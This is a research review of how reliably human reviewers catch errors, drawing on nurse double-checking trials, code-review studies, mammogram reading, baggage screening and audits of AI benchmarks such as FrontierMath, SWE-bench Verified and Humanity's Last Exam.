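The double-check pairs did better than the product formula predicts from the single-check results, which is a detection rate of 79% for the vial error and 17% for the dose error. That doesn't show that the nurses complemented each other unusually well, because nurses may be more careful with insulin than with midazolam, and the dose figures come from two of 22 single-check pairs and seven of 21 double-check pairs. Four of the single-check pairs also chose to double-check, which would tend to make the difference between the groups smaller.

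The two errors in Douglass's trial require different kinds of review. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) define a check as comparing information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. By that definition, spotting a wrong vial is a check, but noticing that a dose is wrong for the patient's weight requires critical thinking. Hospitals call both "double checking". Two thirds of the double-check pairs in the trial still missed the wrong dose. Reviewing a proof or a legal opinion also mostly requires critical thinking.

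Some second nurses in that trial also made things worse by rushing colleagues who had doubts or reassuring them that nothing was wrong. Pairs who checked separately caught both errors more often than pairs who primed each other. But the nurses chose how to check, so the more careful pairs may have chosen to check separately.

Telling the second nurse exactly what to verify can matter more than adding the nurse. In a 2010 simulation of chemotherapy that ISMP describes, second nurses detected 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the choice of checklist made no significant difference for errors in programming the infusion pump, and a general reminder to think critically had almost no effect. A checklist for an expert's answer would therefore have the reviewer recalculate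 a named figure or open a particular citation, instead of judging in general whether the answer is accurate.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of opioid administration, physicians were more likely to notice that a patient had a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants checked expiry dates more diligently. A nurse and a physician would therefore probably catch more of these hazards between them than two nurses or two physicians.

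### The written rule and the ward

Simulations show what nurses can do when researchers set up the check. Between April and September 2016, Westbrook's team observed actual practice on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They recorded each drug and how the nurses checked it, without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the observer's record with the chart to find errors.

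Hospital policy required a blind double check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy listed the steps, included a flow chart, and instructed nurses not to share details that could influence each other's checks.

| What nurses did when policy required a blind double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blind double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Open double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 | 6.5% |

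A hospital that counted only whether two nurses had completed a check would have recorded 93.5% compliance, but nurses followed the rule as written for about 1 in 100 doses. The study classified a check as open if the nurses shared information at even one step, so some open checks may have been largely blind. It couldn't determine whether the amount of sharing mattered.

The required double checks brought no measurable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy except errors in timing. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio for an error with double checking was 0.89, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21. The results are therefore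 consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. The team estimated that second checks took 133 nurse-hours a day at the hospital and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

For another 1,577 doses, policy let the nurse decide whether to get a second check. Nurses asked for one on 416 of these doses, and it was almost always an open check. Errors were less common with the check (29 per 100 doses) than without it (37 per 100), and the adjusted odds ratio of 0.71 was statistically significant. Open checks may therefore have some value. They may work better when a nurse asks for help with a doubtful dose, because the colleague then has a specific question to answer, whereas someone who has to approve every dose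 may soon do it out of habit.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the nurses decided which doses got a second check. They double-checked more often when they weren't multitasking, which would itself lead to fewer errors. The team adjusted for multitasking, but no observer could record how worried a nurse was or how difficult a dose seemed. The same problem affects the required checks. If nurses skipped them mainly for doses that looked easy, the unchecked doses would have had fewer errors to begin with, which would hide a real benefit.

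The study also couldn't measure what blind double checking achieves on a ward, because nurses so rarely did it. Its result is compatible with that of the 2026 trial, since it applies to the rule as nurses practised it, while the trial measured the procedure under conditions the researchers controlled. After the trial, nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that blind double checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

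### When a signature stands in for a check

Nurses can complete most of a double check and still skip the part that requires the most thought. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama and colleagues (2020), describes a study of 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital. Nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant performed one of the seven items in the double check.

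*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a review of why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowding and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. Nurses also skip checks that they think are unnecessary. The review cautions that a documented double check is not necessarily independent or attentive. Another reason may be that practitioners prefer to check together. In a survey that ISMP cites, three quarters did, and only a quarter considered independence essential.

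Some of these problems are easier to solve in a feedback project. Its software can hide the first grade until the second reviewer has entered their own, whereas two nurses at the same medicine trolley can hardly avoid sharing information. But software can't ensure that the reviewer has worked through the answer. A reviewer can open a file, leave it on the screen for an hour and click "approve", and the log will look the same as if they had checked every step.

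### What the wider evidence can settle

Koyama and colleagues searched for research up to October 2018 and found only 13 studies that measured either the effect of double checking or how often nurses did it. They rated three as good quality. One of these reported only how often nurses double checked. Another, from Finland, covered 1,058 observed doses and found that double checking was associated with lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.44), but again nurses had not assigned the checks at random. The third was Douglass and colleagues' trial.

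Even the randomised trials on real wards are hard to interpret. In one, researchers followed about 129,000 doses on three Australian geriatric wards and recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, or about one fewer error per 1,200 doses. But they found errors through charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss most mistakes. The observers in Sydney counted errors at hundreds of times that rate, though they worked on children's wards and used a much broader definition. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group. That difference would make double checking look better than it was. Even so, the benefit was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses.

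Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double checking reduces errors or harm. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objected that both good-quality studies of effectiveness had found a benefit. The dispute is partly about how to interpret Douglass and colleagues' small trial. Its confidence interval was 0.9 to 28 for the wrong-dose error, which includes the possibility of no effect, and 1.0 to 409 for the wrong vial. PSQH is right that both results favour double checking, but the intervals are too wide to estimate the size of the benefit with much precision.

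The 2026 trial provides much stronger evidence that blind double checks find more errors, at least in a simulation. Westbrook still argues, on grounds of cost and feasibility as well as detection, that hospitals should end mandatory double checking and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion. Westbrook also co-wrote Koyama's review and led the Sydney study, so the three main pieces of evidence come from overlapping teams. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* reports that Westbrook has received five million dollars to lead a national programme to replace routine double checks for children's medicines.

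Other forms of cross-checking have done better. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency physicians cross-checked each other. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses.

Westbrook cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase significantly. This is reassuring about large harms, but reported errors are a poor measure of how many errors nurses make.

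*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to make single checking the default in six hospital services in England. Newly qualified and temporary nurses will be encouraged to ask a colleague about a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation, instead of repeating the whole check together. Observers will record how nurses give medicines before and after the change. The study has no randomised comparison group and is meant to prepare for a randomised trial that could measure whether errors increase.

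## Fatigue, reading order and rare errors

Even a reviewer with no colleague to rely on catches more errors at some times than at others. People often attribute this to fatigue, a word that covers three separate effects. Detection may decline the longer someone works without a break, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Reviewers may also pay less attention to items late in a batch, even a short one. And people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even on the first item of the day.

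Breaks should help if reviewers get worse over time, and changing the order can keep the same items from always coming last. Neither helps a reviewer who misses errors because they are rare.

### Review size and speed at Cisco

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises programmers to review code for no more than about an hour at a time. It describes 2,500 reviews that 50 developers at Cisco carried out over ten months ending in 2006, covering 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear, which sells the review software that Cisco used, ran the analysis.

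Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and Smart Bear set 400 lines as the absolute maximum. They also found fewer when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Smart Bear's time limit follows from these two figures, since reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. Smart Bear also says that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes, but the article doesn't compare the defects found early and late in a session.

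The study also has the same weakness as the Lucent trial, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The average review covered 1,280 lines, and large changes may include long stretches of routine code with few defects. A low defect count can mean poor reviewing or good code, and Smart Bear interprets it both ways. It attributes low counts in large reviews to overwhelmed reviewers. But in the reviews where authors had added notes for the reviewers, about 15% of the total, it attributes very low counts to authors having already found their own mistakes. Smart Bear checked 300 of these reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes, which suggests they were paying attention but doesn't show how many defects they missed.

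*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) directly tested whether smaller pieces help reviewers. In the experiment, 28 developers reviewed the same changes, either all together or split into two parts by purpose. Developers who got two parts raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in defects found.

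### Files at the end of the list

Review tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) from 138 Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. A blogger's reanalysis of the data, Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, estimates that comments fall by about 16% with each successive file, so the fifth file gets about half as many as the first.

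Reviewers who comment less do not necessarily catch fewer errors. A reviewer who has explained a recurring problem in the first file may not repeat the point in the next four, and a reviewer who reads a file carefully may find nothing wrong and leave no comment. Many comments, including most of those at Lucent, are not about defects.

Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, mostly software developers, reviewed five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted bug, and the researchers randomly chose which bug came first. One bug left customers at a certain membership level without their discount. The other, a missing "break" instruction, made the program apply two shipping rates to British orders.

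| Participants who found the bug | In the first file | In the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both bugs combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file. The share of people who found it fell by less, about two fifths, because odds compare finders with non-finders. The difference for the other bug could be chance, but it went in the same direction and the experiment was small, so position may still affect whether people find such bugs.

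Long working hours can't explain this result, because the five files had about 250 lines in total, which is within Smart Bear's limits. Participants seem to have spent less time on the last file, which they had on screen for 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 for the first. About three quarters said that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it, so reviewers who say they read everything with equal care may be wrong.

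Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, used 330,343 pull requests to test whether a file's position was linked to later bug fixes. Among files changed again in the next pull request, that change fixed a bug in 56.7% of files in first place and 61.5% of files in thirtieth place. This small rise is hard to interpret because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and these may be riskier for other reasons. The later fix may also be for a bug that the reviewer had no chance to see.

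Rahman and colleagues also found that files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a review comment. Reviewers apparently noticed that these files were troublesome but didn't find everything wrong with them.

### Long sessions in the laboratory and the clinic

Evidence that detection declines over time dates from the Second World War, when British radar operators began to miss more submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and more aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked air force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They also detected fewer of these jumps after half an hour. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes similar declines in many later experiments, including simulated baggage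 screening and assembly-line inspection. Airport rules now limit continuous viewing of X-ray images to 20 or 30 minutes.

If reviewers tire, two people who work through a batch in the same order will be least alert for the same items. Reversing the order for one of them would make them less likely to miss the same errors, with almost no extra work. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this in the English breast screening programme, where two specialists read every woman's mammograms.

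The trial ran for a year at each of 46 centres, with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches, typically of about 35 women, for both specialists to read in the same order or in opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches, both specialists read backwards, so that a reader working backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

| | Same order | Opposite orders |
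|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 597,505 | 596,642 |
| Cancers detected | 5,212 (0.87%) | 5,272 (0.88%) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Cases where the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 points, excludes that. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that concealed the decision.

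The remedy apparently failed because there was no decline in detection to correct. Readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. However, the share of women they recalled for tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over 40 cases.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short to show a decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore used the trial's time stamps in the 2024 paper to study longer sessions, in which readers moved between batches without a 20-minute break. Three years of follow-up also revealed another 2,046 women with cancers that screening had not detected. The share of cancers that readers detected did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. After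 a break, readers were slower again and recalled more women.

In an observational study in Norway, cancer detection did fall slightly over the first 100 cases, by 5%, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter about what they flagged. English readers may have started out flagging so many faint signs that becoming stricter made them miss few additional cancers. But the two programmes also screen different populations, so this explanation is uncertain.

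### Why laboratory decline may not carry over

The signal in Mackworth's test lasted only an instant, so a volunteer could miss it through a brief lapse in attention. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader whose attention drifts can look again. Radiologists also know that a missed cancer could kill the patient, whereas a volunteer watching a clock has little at stake. The English readers were also experienced, as each had to read at least 5,000 cases a year.

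Control over the pace of work may matter too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport screeners whose detection declined over time only when bags arrived quickly. The radiologists could stop when they felt tired, so the longest sessions may come from those who still felt alert. The researchers found the same fall in recalls when they compared sessions of similar length, but that doesn't show what would happen if a manager made tired readers continue.

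Grading a proof is more like reading mammograms than watching radar, because the proof stays on the screen and the grader sets the pace. But the typical mammogram decision took 36 seconds, while reviewing one graded solution for *Hard2Verify* took an average of 63 minutes and required the reviewer to keep a long argument in mind. The English data can't rule out a decline within a single review of that length.

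### Why people miss rare errors

In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for targets missed 7% of them when half of the images contained a target and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

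People tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates this reluctance to report targets from a loss of ability to spot them. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each answer looks and flags every answer that scores above a threshold. Correct answers score 0 on average and wrong ones 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1.

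| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers missed | 7% | 31% |
| Correct answers flagged | 16% | 2% |
| Total mistakes in 1,000 answers, 500 of them wrong | 113 | 166 |
| Total mistakes in 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong | 158 | 26 |

The reviewer can tell right from wrong equally well at both thresholds. If errors are rare, the reviewer makes far fewer mistakes overall with the higher threshold, so someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should use it. But a missed error may do much more harm than a false alarm.

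Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people set a much higher threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare, but found no reliable loss in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The shift in threshold was no smaller for professionals than for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that publication bias inflates the average.

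Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, helping reviewers stay engaged matters more than encouraging them to flag doubtful items.

The effect also occurs in clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 as one set. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in the later session. Some of that difference could have come from the setting, since people may try harder when they know they are being tested.

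Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each decision makes the effect stronger, probably because people are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of expert feedback seldom learn straight away whether they were right, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and stretched a category to include milder cases as clear examples became rare. A reviewer who finds few real errors might also start to flag trivial ones. That might be why reviewers at Lucent raised just as many points while finding fewer true defects, although the researchers didn't test this.

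### Each layer makes errors rarer

When one reviewer catches most of the errors, the next reviewer sees fewer of them. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports figures from 99,013 mammograms. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Counting only cancers that at least one of the two found, the rate was 7 per 1,000 among all the women but less than 1 per 1,000 among those the first reader had cleared. The second reader recalled 7.5 additional women for each additional cancer found, compared with 4.8 women per cancer for the first reader.

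The second reader in that study examined every case without knowing the first reader's decision, so they still saw cancers at the original rate. In a pipeline where writers correct the errors caught in each review before the next one, later reviewers see only the errors that earlier reviewers missed. By the product formula, three reviewers who each catch 70% of the errors that reach them would leave about 3 of every 100. If rarity lowers the second reviewer's detection rate to 60% and the third's to 50%, they would leave 6. These rates are invented, and they don't account for the remaining errors also being harder to find.

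The last reviewer therefore works under the worst conditions, because the errors left to find are the fewest and the hardest to catch. Errors in the final layer of a good pipeline are rarer than the targets in Cymek's visual-search experiments, which appeared in a tenth of the images. But a reviewer who has become reluctant to flag anything also spoils fewer correct answers, and when errors are rare, this could prevent more damage than the extra misses cause.

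Blind review of uncorrected work avoids the problem, since both reviewers see errors at the original rate. Alternatively, the first reviewer can pass on only suspicious items. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that disease is much more common among patients whom an earlier screening has referred. In the study of 99,013 mammograms, 21% of the women whom the first reader recalled had cancer, compared with 0.7% of all women. But this approach leaves in any errors the first reviewer missed.

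### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airports have the same problem, because almost no bag contains a bomb. Many therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it. Supervisors also use the results to pick out screeners who need more training. Expert feedback projects can already plant errors to measure detection, and airports use the same method to keep screeners attentive.

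Laboratory evidence supports the idea. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes one of Wolfe's experiments, in which people searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target. Ten short blocks with feedback, in which half of the images contained targets, interrupted the search. People then missed no more targets among the rare cases than in these blocks, but they raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team had tried six other remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, and that none of them improved detection of rare targets.

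In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the planted targets through the work, as airports do. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts and feedback helped the students find more of the other Ts, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more readily at shapes like the planted ones but did not examine more of the display.

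This limits how much planted errors can help with expert feedback. Planted arithmetic slips may make a reviewer better at spotting arithmetic slips but not misapplied theorems. It would be safest to plant several kinds of error that earlier reviewers have missed.

Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the composite images from their airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers estimated that 34% looked unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners caught 88% of the planted threats, but they may have caught some of them by recognising the images as fake. In an undercover test that Taylor-Phillips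 and colleagues mention, airport staff missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The two figures come from different settings, but a high score on planted images does not guarantee that screeners will catch a real threat.

Becker and colleagues say that planting targets might directly help people detect real threats at airports, but that this still needs support. Chen and Howe tested whether planting targets could replace a second reader for the same amount of work. Each image had either two readers or a single reader who also examined many planted targets, and other people checked what the readers reported. With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not convincingly improve. Each experiment had only about 14 initial readers.

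Planting wrong answers also adds many hours of work when each item takes a long time to review. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a project would have to add 100 wrong answers to raise the error rate its reviewers see to 10%. Reviewing them would take 105 hours at 63 minutes each, as in *Hard2Verify*, plus the time to write them.

### No direct measurements on annotators

None of these studies measured people who grade or correct AI answers. The 2026 experiments used simple visual searches, and Rahman and colleagues studied code. The size of each effect in expert feedback is therefore unknown, and the results for mammograms and code can only suggest what to look for.

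Annotation companies could measure the effects of fatigue, reading order and rarity during ordinary work by planting the same kinds of error throughout, giving each reviewer the items in a different random order, and recording the time of every decision and break. They could then separate fatigue from reading order by comparing items that reviewers reached at the same position in a batch but at different lengths of time since their last break. To measure the effect of rarity, they could vary the number of planted errors between batches and compare how often reviewers catch the same errors.

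## Audits of expert-written test sets that had passed review

Published AI test sets, also called benchmarks, resemble expert feedback data more than mammograms or computer code do, because specialists write or screen the items and other specialists review them. Companies quote benchmark scores when they announce new models, which gives both the test makers and outsiders a reason to look for mistakes after release. Several have published what they found.

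These audits count the errors that remained after review. They can't show what each layer of review contributed, because nobody released the same items with fewer reviews. Calculating the share of errors that reviewers caught also requires knowing how many they removed. For some test sets, the published figures allow a rough estimate of that share.

### A sample check that found too little

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer that a program can check.

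For *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Additional reviews of a random subsample then found errors that needed correcting in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this rate comparable to those of other major test sets, and planned more expert review and larger rewards for people who reported errors.

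Epoch AI continued to use a low estimate of FrontierMath's error rate. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original release's estimate of 7% and mentions known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. It also uses 10% as a cautious assumption in a calculation.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right but wanted people to check them. It released a corrected version on 12 June and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

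| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share changed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If the problems in the 2024 subsample were typical, the second reviewers found errors in 5% of problems when about 42% had one, a detection rate of about 12%. Replacing the 5% with Epoch's 7% estimate gives a rate of 17%, and using the cautious 10% gives only 24%.

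This comparison assumes that Epoch counted the same kinds of error each time. The 7% covered fatal ambiguities in a problem's wording and faults in its answer key or checking program. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors behind the 42% as "small but critical", which suggests a similar standard, but some of the 135 corrections may only have clarified wording that most readers would have understood. If only a third of the problems had fatal errors, as the May notice suggested, the 5% and 7% figures imply detection rates of 15% and 21%. The set had also grown since 2024, so the two checks covered somewhat different problems. Even so, the sample check probably missed at least three quarters of the faulty problems.

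One likely reason is that an expert had already approved the problems the second reviewers saw, so the obvious mistakes were gone. Another is that a reviewer has to solve the problem to confirm its answer independently, which can take days. Following the author's solution is much quicker, but it makes it easy to accept the author's unstated assumptions.

The low estimate also affected Epoch's conclusions about AI. In 2025, Epoch pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and found that no model had solved 43% of them. After allowing for problems that more runs might solve, and assuming that 10% of the problems were faulty, it estimated that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But 43% of the problems in those tiers turned out to be faulty. The unsolved problems and the faulty ones need not be the same, because a model can guess the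 intended meaning of a badly worded problem. Still, the share of problems that were both sound and out of reach may have been far below 20%. On the corrected version, all models scored higher, but their ranking changed little.

### Auditing the items a model keeps failing

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software. Each item pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The model doesn't see the tests, and its code has to pass all of them.

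Many of these reports and tests made poor exam questions because nobody wrote them for that purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review in which 93 Python developers screened 1,699 items. The developers first had to pass an entrance test, for which OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled 50 items themselves. Three developers then separately rated each item from 0 to 3 on how unclear the report was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem.

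The screening removed 68.3% of the items, and most of the rest went into the 500-item set, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict. But it had plenty of items to choose from, and each mistaken removal lost it only one usable item.

OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered the 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team verified every issue they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

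The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 items OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. A test that rejects correct repairs is one of the main reasons a strong model would fail, so the audited items probably have a higher error rate than the whole set. The 82 flawed items make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

The unaudited items are probably better in at least one respect, because tests that o3 consistently passes must accept at least one repair that a model can find. However, a model may pass unfair tests because it has seen the answer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the report never explicitly requested, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's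 release notes.

An audit that starts from a model's failures is also likely to miss the opposite error, a test so weak that it accepts a wrong repair. Models pass such tests easily, so most of those items would be among the 362. A weak test may do more harm in training than an overly strict one, because it rewards the model for bad work.

The original screening for SWE-bench Verified passed about 539 of 1,699 items and removed the other 1,160. If 16.4% of the items that passed were flawed, three reviewers had approved about 88 flawed items. The screening would then have caught 93% of the flawed items if every removed item was really flawed, or 87% if half of the removals were false alarms. Both figures are too high if the unaudited items contain further flaws. But the screening seems to have been fairly effective, and 16% of the remaining items were still flawed because so many of the original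 items were flawed.

The SWE-bench review was very different from the FrontierMath sample check because its reviewers judged unscreened material and any one of them could remove an item. Both differences raise the detection rate. Letting a single reviewer remove an item is hard to copy when a specialist has spent days writing each one, because few projects can discard two thirds of that work. A project could use OpenAI's published labels to count the items that only one of the three developers had flagged. That would show how much the third label added to the number of removals, though not how many of those removals were justified.

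### A filter that favours wrong answers

Nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them academics, wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test covering more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) how they chose the final 2,500 questions. The prize pool was $500,000, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

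Question writers had to try each question on several leading language models before submitting it, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees picked submissions in their own fields and gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help the writer improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final set from about 6,000 candidates. After release, the makers asked the public to report mistakes.

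The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its accuracy.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. Its staff used one of these tools, together with independent experts, to compare the official answers to HLE's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

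A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, later audited all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). Outside specialists judged each item's question, answer and explanation separately. The team also had several models answer each question eight times to see where the models' answers differed from the official one. Alibaba's own experts then decided which items were sound. If an item looked repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and the in-house experts settled on a final version.

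| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

These figures do not mean that 73% of HLE was wrong, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. It labelled questions in engineering, the humanities and other subjects "uncertain" unless they had passed the first stage. These subjects make up about 22% of HLE, and many of their "uncertain" questions may be sound.

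The scores Zhai and colleagues report allow a better estimate. On questions without images, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points where the team had changed the wording or answer, and by 10 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 10/38 of the total, or about 26%. The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%. So about a quarter of the questions had a fault the team could repair that could affect the score. This is close to what FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology.

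The initial test on language models helps explain why so many wrong answers got in. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question goes forward. Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, that 5% had a wrong official answer, and that the models never gave that wrong answer themselves. All 3,500 of those questions would be among the 13,000 that went to reviewers, so the error rate would rise from 5% to 27% before review began. The reviewers would then have to catch 86% of the errors to bring the rate back down to 5%.

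The 5% is invented, and authors could try one question several times, so the real effect may have been smaller. But the scores after repair fit this explanation. If many of the changed questions had passed the filter only because their official answers were wrong, they should be easier than average once corrected. GPT-5.2 answered 52% of them correctly, compared with 43% of the whole corrected set, and the other models also did better on the changed questions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the team also used models to find doubtful questions and suggest repairs, which makes the models more likely to agree with the new answers.

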